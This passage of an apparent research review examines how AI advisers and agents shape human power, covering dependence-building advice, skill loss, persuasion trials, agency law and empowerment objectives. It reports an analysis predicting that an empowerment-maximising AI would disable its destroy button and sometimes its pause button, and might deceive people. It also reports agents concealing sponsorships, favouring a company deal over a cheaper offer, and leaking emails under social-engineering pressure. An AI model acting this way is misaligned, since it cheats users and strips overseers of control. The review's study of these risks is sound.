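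The conclusions change if ordinary answers also build reliance. Suppose an ordinary answer has an η of 0.005, half that of a dependence-building message. After 100 ordinary answers, reliance would be 39%. At γ = 0.95, the adviser would no longer gain from sending dependence-building messages, because the extra reliance from each would bring in only about 0.087 of later approval, less than the 0.1 it gives up. The adviser would still acquire considerable power through ordinary answers, without any incentive to seek it, and shortening the sessions to remove that incentive would not address this cause.

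Oberman's assumption that c is positive, meaning that people like a dependence-building message slightly less than a helpful answer, may also be unrealistic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality than responses that did not flatter them. If c is zero, the adviser gains from building reliance in any session of two rounds or more. If c is negative, the adviser gains even in a single round, so even a reset after every round would not remove the incentive. A cap would still limit the loss.

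Oberman's adviser needs patience, which affects how well the theorem applies to present systems. *Position* (2026) argues that training mostly rewards the next response and that developers rarely measure longer-run outcomes. A system trained this way may have little patience. But if flattery wins approval at once, training can produce behaviour that builds dependence even in a system that never plans ahead.

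### Compliance, separate habits and changing wants

Someone who uses a message to form their own plan, like the driver who infers traffic ahead, could do better than the person in Oberman's model. Oberman shows that reading the messages never lowers a person's guaranteed value, and that it makes no difference when ε is 0 or 1. It is still an open question whether this reader's guaranteed value falls steadily between 0 and 1.

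Treating reliance as one number also obscures which decisions the assistant influences. Suppose someone follows 90% of an assistant's advice about routes and none of its advice about money, and asks about each equally often. Their average reliance is 45%, but the assistant has almost complete control over their routes and no influence over their savings. A cap on the average would do little to protect them on the road. The single number would be more accurate if trust in one area spread to the others, but whether it does is outside the model's scope.

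The model does not cover changes in what people want. Oberman measures the loss against the person's original goals, and reliance affects only their ability to pursue them. But an adviser might persuade someone who valued the hard task to prefer the easy one. That person would then choose the easy task freely and have no complaint, even though they would have lost everything by their original goals and nothing by their new ones. Deciding which goals to judge by requires a view about which changes of mind are legitimate, since good teachers also change what their students want.

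Using an adviser can even weaken the wish to ask other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that a flattering AI narrowed people's preference for advice from friends and family. In Emerson's terms, this would deepen dependence by making the alternatives less attractive, even though the friends are still available.

### Skills lost through disuse

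Oberman also assumes that what the person could do alone never changes. This is too optimistic, because the driver who can no longer work out the route would be worse off than before the assistant arrived, even if they stopped relying on it overnight. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found such an effect in a short experiment, where people who had lost AI help solved fewer reading problems than people who had never had it.

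Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the loss of skill directly. A person has skill θ, between 0 and 1, and delegates a share p of their tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. The two quantities change together:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

Skill grows with the tasks people do themselves and decays with the tasks they delegate, at a rate that depends on Δ. The squared terms measure how badly the person and the AI perform. People delegate more when the AI does better and less when they do better themselves, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. The model includes no flattery or deliberate attempt to build dependence.

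The person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses the skill. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on the starting point. With Δ = 2 and θₐ = 0.5, a person exactly as skilled as the AI becomes fully skilled if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and dependent if they start by delegating more. A better AI makes dependence more likely. With θₐ = 0.8, the same person becomes dependent if they start by delegating more than 11% of their tasks, and possibly even if they start with less.

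Huang and Vishnoi also prove that people who start out less skilled than the AI eventually perform worse than they would have without it, even if it helped at first. The result depends on the assumption that people who practise alone approach perfection, and so eventually overtake any imperfect AI. This assumption will often be false. If an AI is better than a person could ever become, someone who delegates to it can lose the skill and still produce better work.

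Oberman expects neither caps nor resets to limit the loss of skill. That seems right for resets, since forgetting a habit of compliance does not bring back the ability to navigate. But Huang and Vishnoi's equations suggest that a cap would help, because it preserves practice. When Δ is 2, the skill of a person who always delegates a tenth of their tasks settles at about 0.82, compared with about 0.33 for someone who always delegates half.

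Whether a lost skill can return depends on how people relearn. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models learning as proportional to the skill that remains, so a skill that has fallen to zero cannot recover even if the AI is removed. In the model, any skill above zero grows back once the AI is gone, though perhaps very slowly. The model leaves out lessons, which might restore even a skill that has been lost completely. But the loss may still be permanent in practice if everyone who could have taught the skill has lost it too.

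### The case for relying on good advice

Relying on an adviser that knows more can also be sensible. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points out that research since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction has found that statistical methods can outperform human judgement in some fields. A doctor who overrules a better method to stay independent may harm patients.

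Suppose a person choosing alone picks the better of two options 60% of the time, while an honest adviser picks it 90% of the time. The table compares what the person gets from this adviser with what they could guarantee if the adviser always recommended the worse option.

| Reliance | Good choices with the honest adviser | Good choices the person can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 30% |
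| 1 | 90% | 0% |

Oberman counts both losses and gains. The person's overall loss is the value already steered away, plus the fall in guaranteed value, minus a credit for how much better the adviser behaves than the worst possible one. At a reliance of 0.5, nothing has been steered away yet, the guaranteed value has fallen by 30 points, and the credit is 45. The overall loss is −15, a gain of 15 points, but the guaranteed value is still only 30%, however well the adviser behaves.

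People can't decide whether to rely on an adviser from a worst-case guarantee, because it ignores how likely the worst case is. In this example, relying on the adviser gives better results on average if the chance that it always recommends the worse option is below one in three. The chance may be far lower for a well-tested medical system, and people who refused its help to stay independent would then get worse results on average. But the chance may change as reliance grows. A company whose users have stopped checking the advice has more to gain from changing it, and less risk of losing them if it does.

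Losing a skill matters less when something dependable replaces it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, do not consider people disempowered when they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately or act on their own values. Judging whether advice is good is one of those skills, because without it a person cannot tell when to stop following the advice. The forum post's writer tries to protect this skill by drafting important decisions before asking an AI, but admits that the draft is usually worse than the AI's and that the habit often slips.

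## How far people act on what AI systems tell them

Researchers can test whether people know when to ignore AI advice. The best tests vary the advice at random, because the resulting difference in what people do measures the adviser's borrowed power.

### Good and bad advice

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds that tracked the same market but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Which fund was better depended on how much the person had already decided to invest, not on how the market performed. For example, with a payment of 100 units and no market growth, Fund A left 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units and Fund B left 94 × 0.97 = 91.2.

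A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the funds, picked at random by the researchers. In a second version, investors knew the chatbot came from a bank, played by another participant who could earn a bonus from their choice. In a third, a human participant gave the advice and could earn a commission. Of 300 investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each kind of adviser, with 600 investors in each row.

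| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

If the chatbot never put anyone off the fund it promoted, good advice corrected about 65% of the investors who would have chosen the worse fund on their own, and bad advice misled about 46% of those who would have chosen the better one. People were therefore somewhat harder to mislead than to help, perhaps because some of them had worked out which fund was better. When the chatbot recommended the better fund, 13% still chose the worse one.

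Telling investors about the bank's interest made no clear difference. The warning gave them a reason to be suspicious but didn't help them choose, because it didn't disclose which fund would earn the bonus or whether that fund was the worse one.

Little money depended on the choice, since the worse fund cost an investor less than 9p on average under the experiment's formula, whatever the size of the investment. People might check more carefully before choosing a pension. But small differences in fees are easy to overlook in real life too, and they can add up to a lot of money over thirty years.

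Investors in this experiment had to choose a fund, but people who don't know an answer can often decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI model they used almost always got such details wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult the AI. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

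Access to AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In the second design, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, and the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When people with AI gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted it slightly less often and their accuracy rose to 17%. In a later experiment that reminded people of the money before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but those without AI declined 41% of the time. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically.

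Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI cannot be sensible delegation here, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail. Someone who has found AI reliable on other facts could reasonably trust it on these. The experiments show how much harm deference can do when the advice is bad, but not how often people get bad advice. Newer models answered many of the same questions correctly, though all the models tested got the hardest one wrong.

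Deferring to good advice can also bring large gains. Stanford's business school describes a simulation of people following AI advice about their finances. Most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000. The comparison suggests how much the advice could be worth to someone who followed it, but it doesn't show that people would manage to follow it.

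### Changing opinions

Other trials test whether AI can change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

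The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Human persuaders raised it by less, and the table shows their figure and the difference.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
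| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. Before their second attempt, they spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge follows evidence because the law guarantees that it is honest, but the people in these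 conversations changed their minds without such a guarantee.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, when 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining AI effect is small, but it came from a single conversation, and many people talk to AI systems every week.

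### Getting people to act

A change of opinion may not lead to action, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions. 14,779 UK adults chatted with an AI model, which in most cases tried to persuade them to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

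The effect on donations varied between experiments. In the first petition experiment, people gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the trial against human persuaders, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 7p.

An earlier trial, published in *Science* in 2025, found that AI changed opinions most effectively by supplying information about an issue. The petition experiments confirmed that this strategy worked well on opinions, but it was the least effective of eight for getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. Across the strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing.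 With only eight strategies, and 15 conditions in the first experiment, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The AI's power over these signers was fully borrowed, since they would not have signed without the conversation. But it overcame little opposition, so it would count for less by Barry's standard. The result doesn't show that the same conversation could have got them to sign a petition they disliked.

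Both sets of trials paid people to take part and asked little of them. Outside a paid survey, a persuader might struggle to hold anyone's attention for ten minutes. But an action can have effects that outlast the influence that produced it. About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the money from the first donations.

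More personal decisions are harder to study, because researchers can't easily see what people do at home. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) relied on participants' own reports. In a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them reported following its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that discussed hobbies. More than 60% of participants followed high-stakes advice, about the same rate as for low-stakes advice.

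These figures do not measure borrowed power directly. An AI might advise someone to see a doctor when that person had already planned to go, and the trial had no group that faced the same problem without advice. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is weak evidence against the idea that they would have acted the same way anyway. People may also have reported following advice because they thought the researchers expected it. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful messages, so the trial does not show whether people would have followed dangerous advice.

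People who received advice on personal problems felt slightly worse straight afterwards than the control group, who chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, there was no difference between the groups.

### Deference in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people choose their own questions, and some ask to be told what to do. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed conversations where the issue was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: how far the conversation might give the user false beliefs, how far the user handed over moral judgements, and how far the user handed over personal decisions and actions. On the last scale, regularly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions counted as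 moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life counted as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, concerning false beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, and each of the other two made up between 0.01% and 0.1%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software.

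Most of these ratings describe what a conversation could lead to, but the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened. In 0.048% of the sampled conversations (roughly 720), users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018% (roughly 270), users had taken actions that did not reflect their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

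The method is better at finding patterns than at measuring how common they are. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test. On a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it for every conversation the human did not rate "severe". The sample also covers only one company's chatbot.

It is also unclear how much Claude changed these users' minds. False beliefs most often came about through Claude's agreement with users, who typically arrived with a suspicion, asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. This resembles Dahl's problem of the chameleon, where someone who goes along with others looks influential. Emphatic agreement may well have strengthened the users' beliefs, but the transcripts cannot show what they would have believed without it.

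In a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did exchanges where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, since people who hold them usually do not know it. The share of positive ratings was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. Users chose whether to give a rating and rated whole conversations, so the ratings do not show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful answer.

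Whether people defer also depends on how the model responds when they try to. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 3,000 simulated questions. The tests covered six behaviours, including asking for missing information, correcting false claims and leaving important decisions to the user. In some tests, the user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. In another, a student asks for help with a statistics problem but doesn't want to be told the solution. A response with guiding questions scored 10 out of 10, and one that simply explained the answer scored 0.

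The models gave low to moderate support overall, and no developer's models did best on every measure. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. The tests for unusual values describe a user who cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and check whether the model pushes the user back towards money.

Some of the scoring is disputable, since an experienced user may want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against trying to maximise the score. The benchmark measures only what models write, not whether people act on it. Someone may ignore a decision that a model makes for them, or take a passing remark as an instruction even though the model declined to decide.

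### Whether reliance grows and skills fade

Oberman assumes that using an adviser can make people rely on it more. In the trial of personal advice, people with more chatbot experience were indeed more likely to follow GPT-4o's recommendations. But the trial did not vary how much experience people had, so this could be because people who trust AI use it more.

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated exchanges with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. However, the researchers did not follow individual users, and different people may have been leaving ratings by the end of the period, so the trend could appear even if nobody's reliance had grown.

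A longer experiment followed the same people through 20 sessions over a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI models that sought a relationship with the user to models that avoided one. The relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood, by about 2.5 percentage points, but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. These models' appeal declined over the month, while people's attachment to them persisted. Persistent attachment might keep people coming back to an adviser, but that doesn't necessarily mean they follow more of its advice.

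None of these studies establishes that using an AI assistant for months makes people follow its advice more often. A direct test would randomly assign people to use an assistant heavily or lightly for several months, then give both groups some wrong advice and count how many people in each group followed it.

The same trial could measure lost skills by taking the assistant away at the end. In the short experiment described in the previous section, people solved fewer reading problems after losing AI help, but this could reflect lower effort as well as weaker skill. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not. Their experiments show that AI changes when people are willing to answer, but not that anyone lost the ability to recognise their own ignorance.

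### Who gained from the influence

The randomised trials show that AI systems can have considerable borrowed power over choices, at least when the stakes are low. Whether this power becomes standing depends on who benefits from it. In the fund experiment, the researchers chose the promoted fund at random, so investors who ignored the advice would have picked it about half the time. Investors who used the bank's chatbot picked it 90% of the time when it was the better fund and 65% when it was the worse one, or about 77% on average. The bonus was £2.50, so the chatbot's influence was worth roughly 70p per investor to the participant who played the bank.

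The human advisers in the same experiment raised the figure to about 66%, which earned them roughly 40p each, so they benefited from influencing someone else's choice. The chatbot had more influence than they did but gained nothing from it. In the other trials, the signatures and donations similarly went to campaigns and charities.

The researchers also set the models' aims. The same chatbot promoted either fund, depending on its instructions. Görlach and Motz measure how far the result would change if a player wanted something else, and in these trials the result changed with what the researchers wanted. Smith and colleagues scored how well an influencing agent did for its user, but the trials with people include no comparable score for the model.

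Users' ratings come closer to benefiting the model, because developers use them in training. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps to guide training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes favoured answers that encouraged users to defer. Training on its scores could make such answers more common in later models. This would spread a behaviour, but it would not show that any model had better achieved its aims. An experiment could test this by giving a model an aim that lasts beyond one conversation, then comparing how well it achieves that aim with and without the chance to influence its users.

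## Power that people and companies hold through AI agents

The participant who played the bank in the fund experiment earned money through a chatbot's persuasion. Anyone who gets things done through an AI agent likewise borrows power, and keeps it only as long as the agent responds to instructions.

### With and without the agent

Suppose a woman might want any one of eight things over the coming year. Her chance of getting whichever she chose would be 0.9 with an AI agent's help and 0.2 without it. A measure of what she can do now gives 0.9, while a measure of what she could still do if the agent were withdrawn gives 0.2. The difference of 0.7 is borrowed power. Her guaranteed value could be even lower than 0.2, because an agent with access to her accounts could obstruct her as well as stop helping.

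The higher figure is the better guide to what will happen. Her results also depend on what she wants, which is Abizadeh's test for power. The lower figure includes outside help too, since she would achieve much less than 0.2 without roads, shops and courts. Anyone who excludes the agent's help therefore needs a reason for including the help she gets from these.

The lower figure shows how exposed she is. If success is worth £100 to her, the agent's help is worth £70, and a company that could withdraw it might charge nearly that much or attach other conditions. But if a rival company's agent would give her a 0.8 chance, the first company can charge only about £10 more than the rival does. She then borrows 0.7 from AI agents in general, but only 0.1 of that depends on the first company. If both agents run on the same underlying model and it fails, she loses the full 0.7.

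Which figure to use depends partly on how likely she is to lose the agent. If the chance is 10%, her average probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Suppose an improved agent raises her chance of success with it from 0.9 to 0.91, but she gets less practice, so her unaided chance falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The first measure rises, but the average falls slightly, to 0.824. The average falls whenever the chance of losing the agent is above about 6%. An AI built to raise the first measure would therefore have no reason to protect her ability to manage alone.

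### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose building an AI to raise a measure of this first kind. The AI has a model of how the world works and of how people behave when they have a given goal. For every goal g that a person might have, it estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve g, given what the AI and everyone else are expected to do. The person's power, in bits, is

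W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

with the sum taken over all the goals. The constant ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. A person who will get the same outcome whatever she does also has 0 bits, even if she likes that outcome, so luck does not count as power. The woman with eight possible goals has log₂(8 × 0.81), or about 2.7 bits, with the agent and log₂(8 × 0.04), or about −1.6 bits, without it. If exactly one of the eight goals must come about, pure chance would give her −3 bits.

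The AI looks for actions that make many goals easier to reach and never tries to work out which goal a person has. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour. The AI also chooses somewhat randomly among good actions, because its formula for power may leave out important aspects, and maximising any imperfect measure can be dangerous.

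Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour without a stated goal, but the test had only one person and a few rooms and objects.

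### The axioms and the behaviour they predict

Heitzig and Potham chose parts of the 2025 formula for convenience. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of it from axioms. A person's power must depend only on how attainable her goals are, whatever they are. Adding a goal she cannot reach must change nothing. Making an easier goal more attainable and a harder one less attainable by the same amount must increase her power, because it gives her something she can rely on. Her total power over two unrelated matters must be the sum of her power over each. With a few technical conditions, these axioms lead to the same logarithmic formula. V(g) now also counts for less the longer the goal takes to reach.

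Further axioms determine how the AI combines different people's power. It must treat everyone alike, and the total must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Adding an all-powerful person must not change the total. The result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is each person's power and ξ sets how strongly the AI protects the weakest. When ξ is 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total stays below 0 however much the other gains. The AI would therefore never take away one person's last choice between two options to benefit the other. When ξ is 2, even unlimited gains by three others could not make up for that loss.

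Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in simple cases. It would keep menus short, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. For someone who picks the right one of six options about 60% of the time, and does worse with longer lists, six is about the best number. It would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of her command by 1%, asking once raises that value from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time lowers it slightly. The AI would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

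Heitzig and Potham predict that the AI would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it. Destroying it would permanently remove the power people get from its help, which the AI counts as a loss to them. It might also disable the pause button if people rely heavily on the AI or are likely to press the button often. In one case Heitzig and Potham computed, the AI kept the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

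This is a serious problem for a measure that counts borrowed power in full. The more a person depends on the AI, the more reason the AI has to stop her from ending the arrangement. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume some chance, at every step, that it will break down or become corrupted and work against people. It would then have a reason to leave people able to cope without it, much like the average of 0.83 in the example. They have not tested this, and someone would have to choose that chance.

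Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might deceive people about one another if the false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. It is debatable whether this matters, because the people would gain power too. But they would have more to lose if the AI later changed.

### Acting in someone's name

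These models assume that the AI serves only people. A commercial agent also depends on the company that built it, and the law has long dealt with whom an agent serves. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyzes AI agents using American agency law, which covers relationships such as those between clients and lawyers. Under that law, an agent agrees to act under the control of another party, called the principal, and contracts the agent signs within its authority bind the principal.

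An agent can sometimes bind the principal without authority to do so. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal may stand if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. Suppose a shop owner's purchasing agent has ordered from the same supplier for a year, and the owner privately tells it to stop. If the agent places another order, the supplier may be able to hold the owner to that order. The committee could likewise be bound by letters its adviser keeps signing after losing permission. Anyone who lends authority may therefore have to tell the people who rely on it before taking it back.

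An AI system is not a legal person, so it is unclear who the agent would be. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests the agent could be the company that provides the system, with the customer as principal. A court would then look at how the company's authority was communicated to others, including through disclaimers and industry standards. Even if the company exceeded its authority, the customer might still be bound if she approved the deal afterwards.

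An AI agent's authority is hard to define in advance. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what to sell and how to market it. Human agents have to interpret such instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes have to ask the principal. As the AI agent decides more for itself, the user's wishes determine less of what it does in her name.

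### Shadow principals and the duty of loyalty

The company that builds an agent can use this discretion too. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) that developers have persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete, influence over what an agent does for its user. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

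The user decides what to buy, but the company decides which seller gets the sale. The company's power is also borrowed, since it comes from users who delegate their shopping. Each user loses only $25, and so has little reason to investigate, but a million such purchases would cost users $25 million. Unlike the chatbots in the persuasion trials, the company clearly gains if the seller pays it for the sales.

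Some evidence suggests that language models will behave this way. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe how Wu and colleagues tested 23 models on shopping recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The tests show how the models respond to such instructions, but not how often companies give them.

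Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry that users will operate AI "double agents" while wrongly believing that nobody else controls them. They point out that the better an agent serves someone, the more she will trust it, and the more harm it can do if it later acts against her interests. Users with enough skill and money can customise their own agents, while others have to take what a company offers. If buyers' and sellers' agents bargain directly, this difference could also affect the prices people pay.

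Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to profit secretly from the principal's business or to help the other side. Kolt suggests a similar duty could guide how AI agents use their discretion. Developers could also train agents to be uncertain about what the user wants, so they ask more often. New York University's Information Law Institute's *AI and Agency Law* programme studies how AI systems could meet duties of loyalty and care in fields such as health and finance. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that courts should adapt agency law case by case, because nobody designing a new system of rules could foresee every complication. Lee also wants to adapt agency law, but thinks its present tools cannot deal with shadow principals.

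Cheong and colleagues doubt that the analogy works at all. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but model trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The agent has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to prove which company caused it. Outsiders can also take over an agent and briefly borrow its owner's power without the owner's consent. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.

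These objections are strong against holding the AI itself responsible, but weaker against holding a company responsible when it takes a commission, because the company has money to lose and the payment leaves a record. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may still fail when agents act very fast and nobody can interpret their decisions. Disclosure alone may not help much, since it made no clear difference in the fund experiment.

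### People the agent does not serve

Even a perfectly loyal agent can reduce other people's power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each tried to reach their own target squares, and boxes blocked some of the paths. The researchers trained an AI assistant that could move the boxes to help only the user.

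A person's empowerment here is how much information her actions give about what the situation will be three steps later. If the bystander ends up in the same place whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if she has less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acts at random. One kind of assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, and another tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander, with 100 random layouts in each row.

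| What the assistant could do | Increased the user's empowerment | Helped with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander. The assistant's objective made the most difference when the assistant was most capable. An assistant that was helping with the user's goal and could freeze the bystander often froze her when she moved near the user. The other kind of assistant expected her to move at random and planned around her, so Yang and colleagues think it had less reason to freeze her.

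Some of this harm exists only in comparison with a random assistant. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not help the user. An assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed her by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering her, even though she lost nothing compared with having no assistant. In the freezing case, by contrast, the assistant took away something she could already do.

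Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward. Heitzig and Potham's formula would involve the same trade-off, although it would give extra weight to whoever had less power. Both approaches also conflict with strict loyalty to the user, and a customer might prefer an agent that ignores everyone else.

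The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour, but real people might complain, move away or get agents of their own. If everyone got an agent, each person might need one just to keep the power she used to have without it. In the earlier example, the person's unaided chance of 0.2 would then fall because other people had agents, even if she lost no skill.

### When institutions need people less

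Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a loss of this kind could affect almost everyone. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, through choices such as how to vote and what to buy, and because they need people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and strikes and boycotts will lose their force. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

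In Emerson's terms, AI gives institutions an alternative to people. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US output has gone to labour for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 12%, workers' total income would double, but they would have much less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

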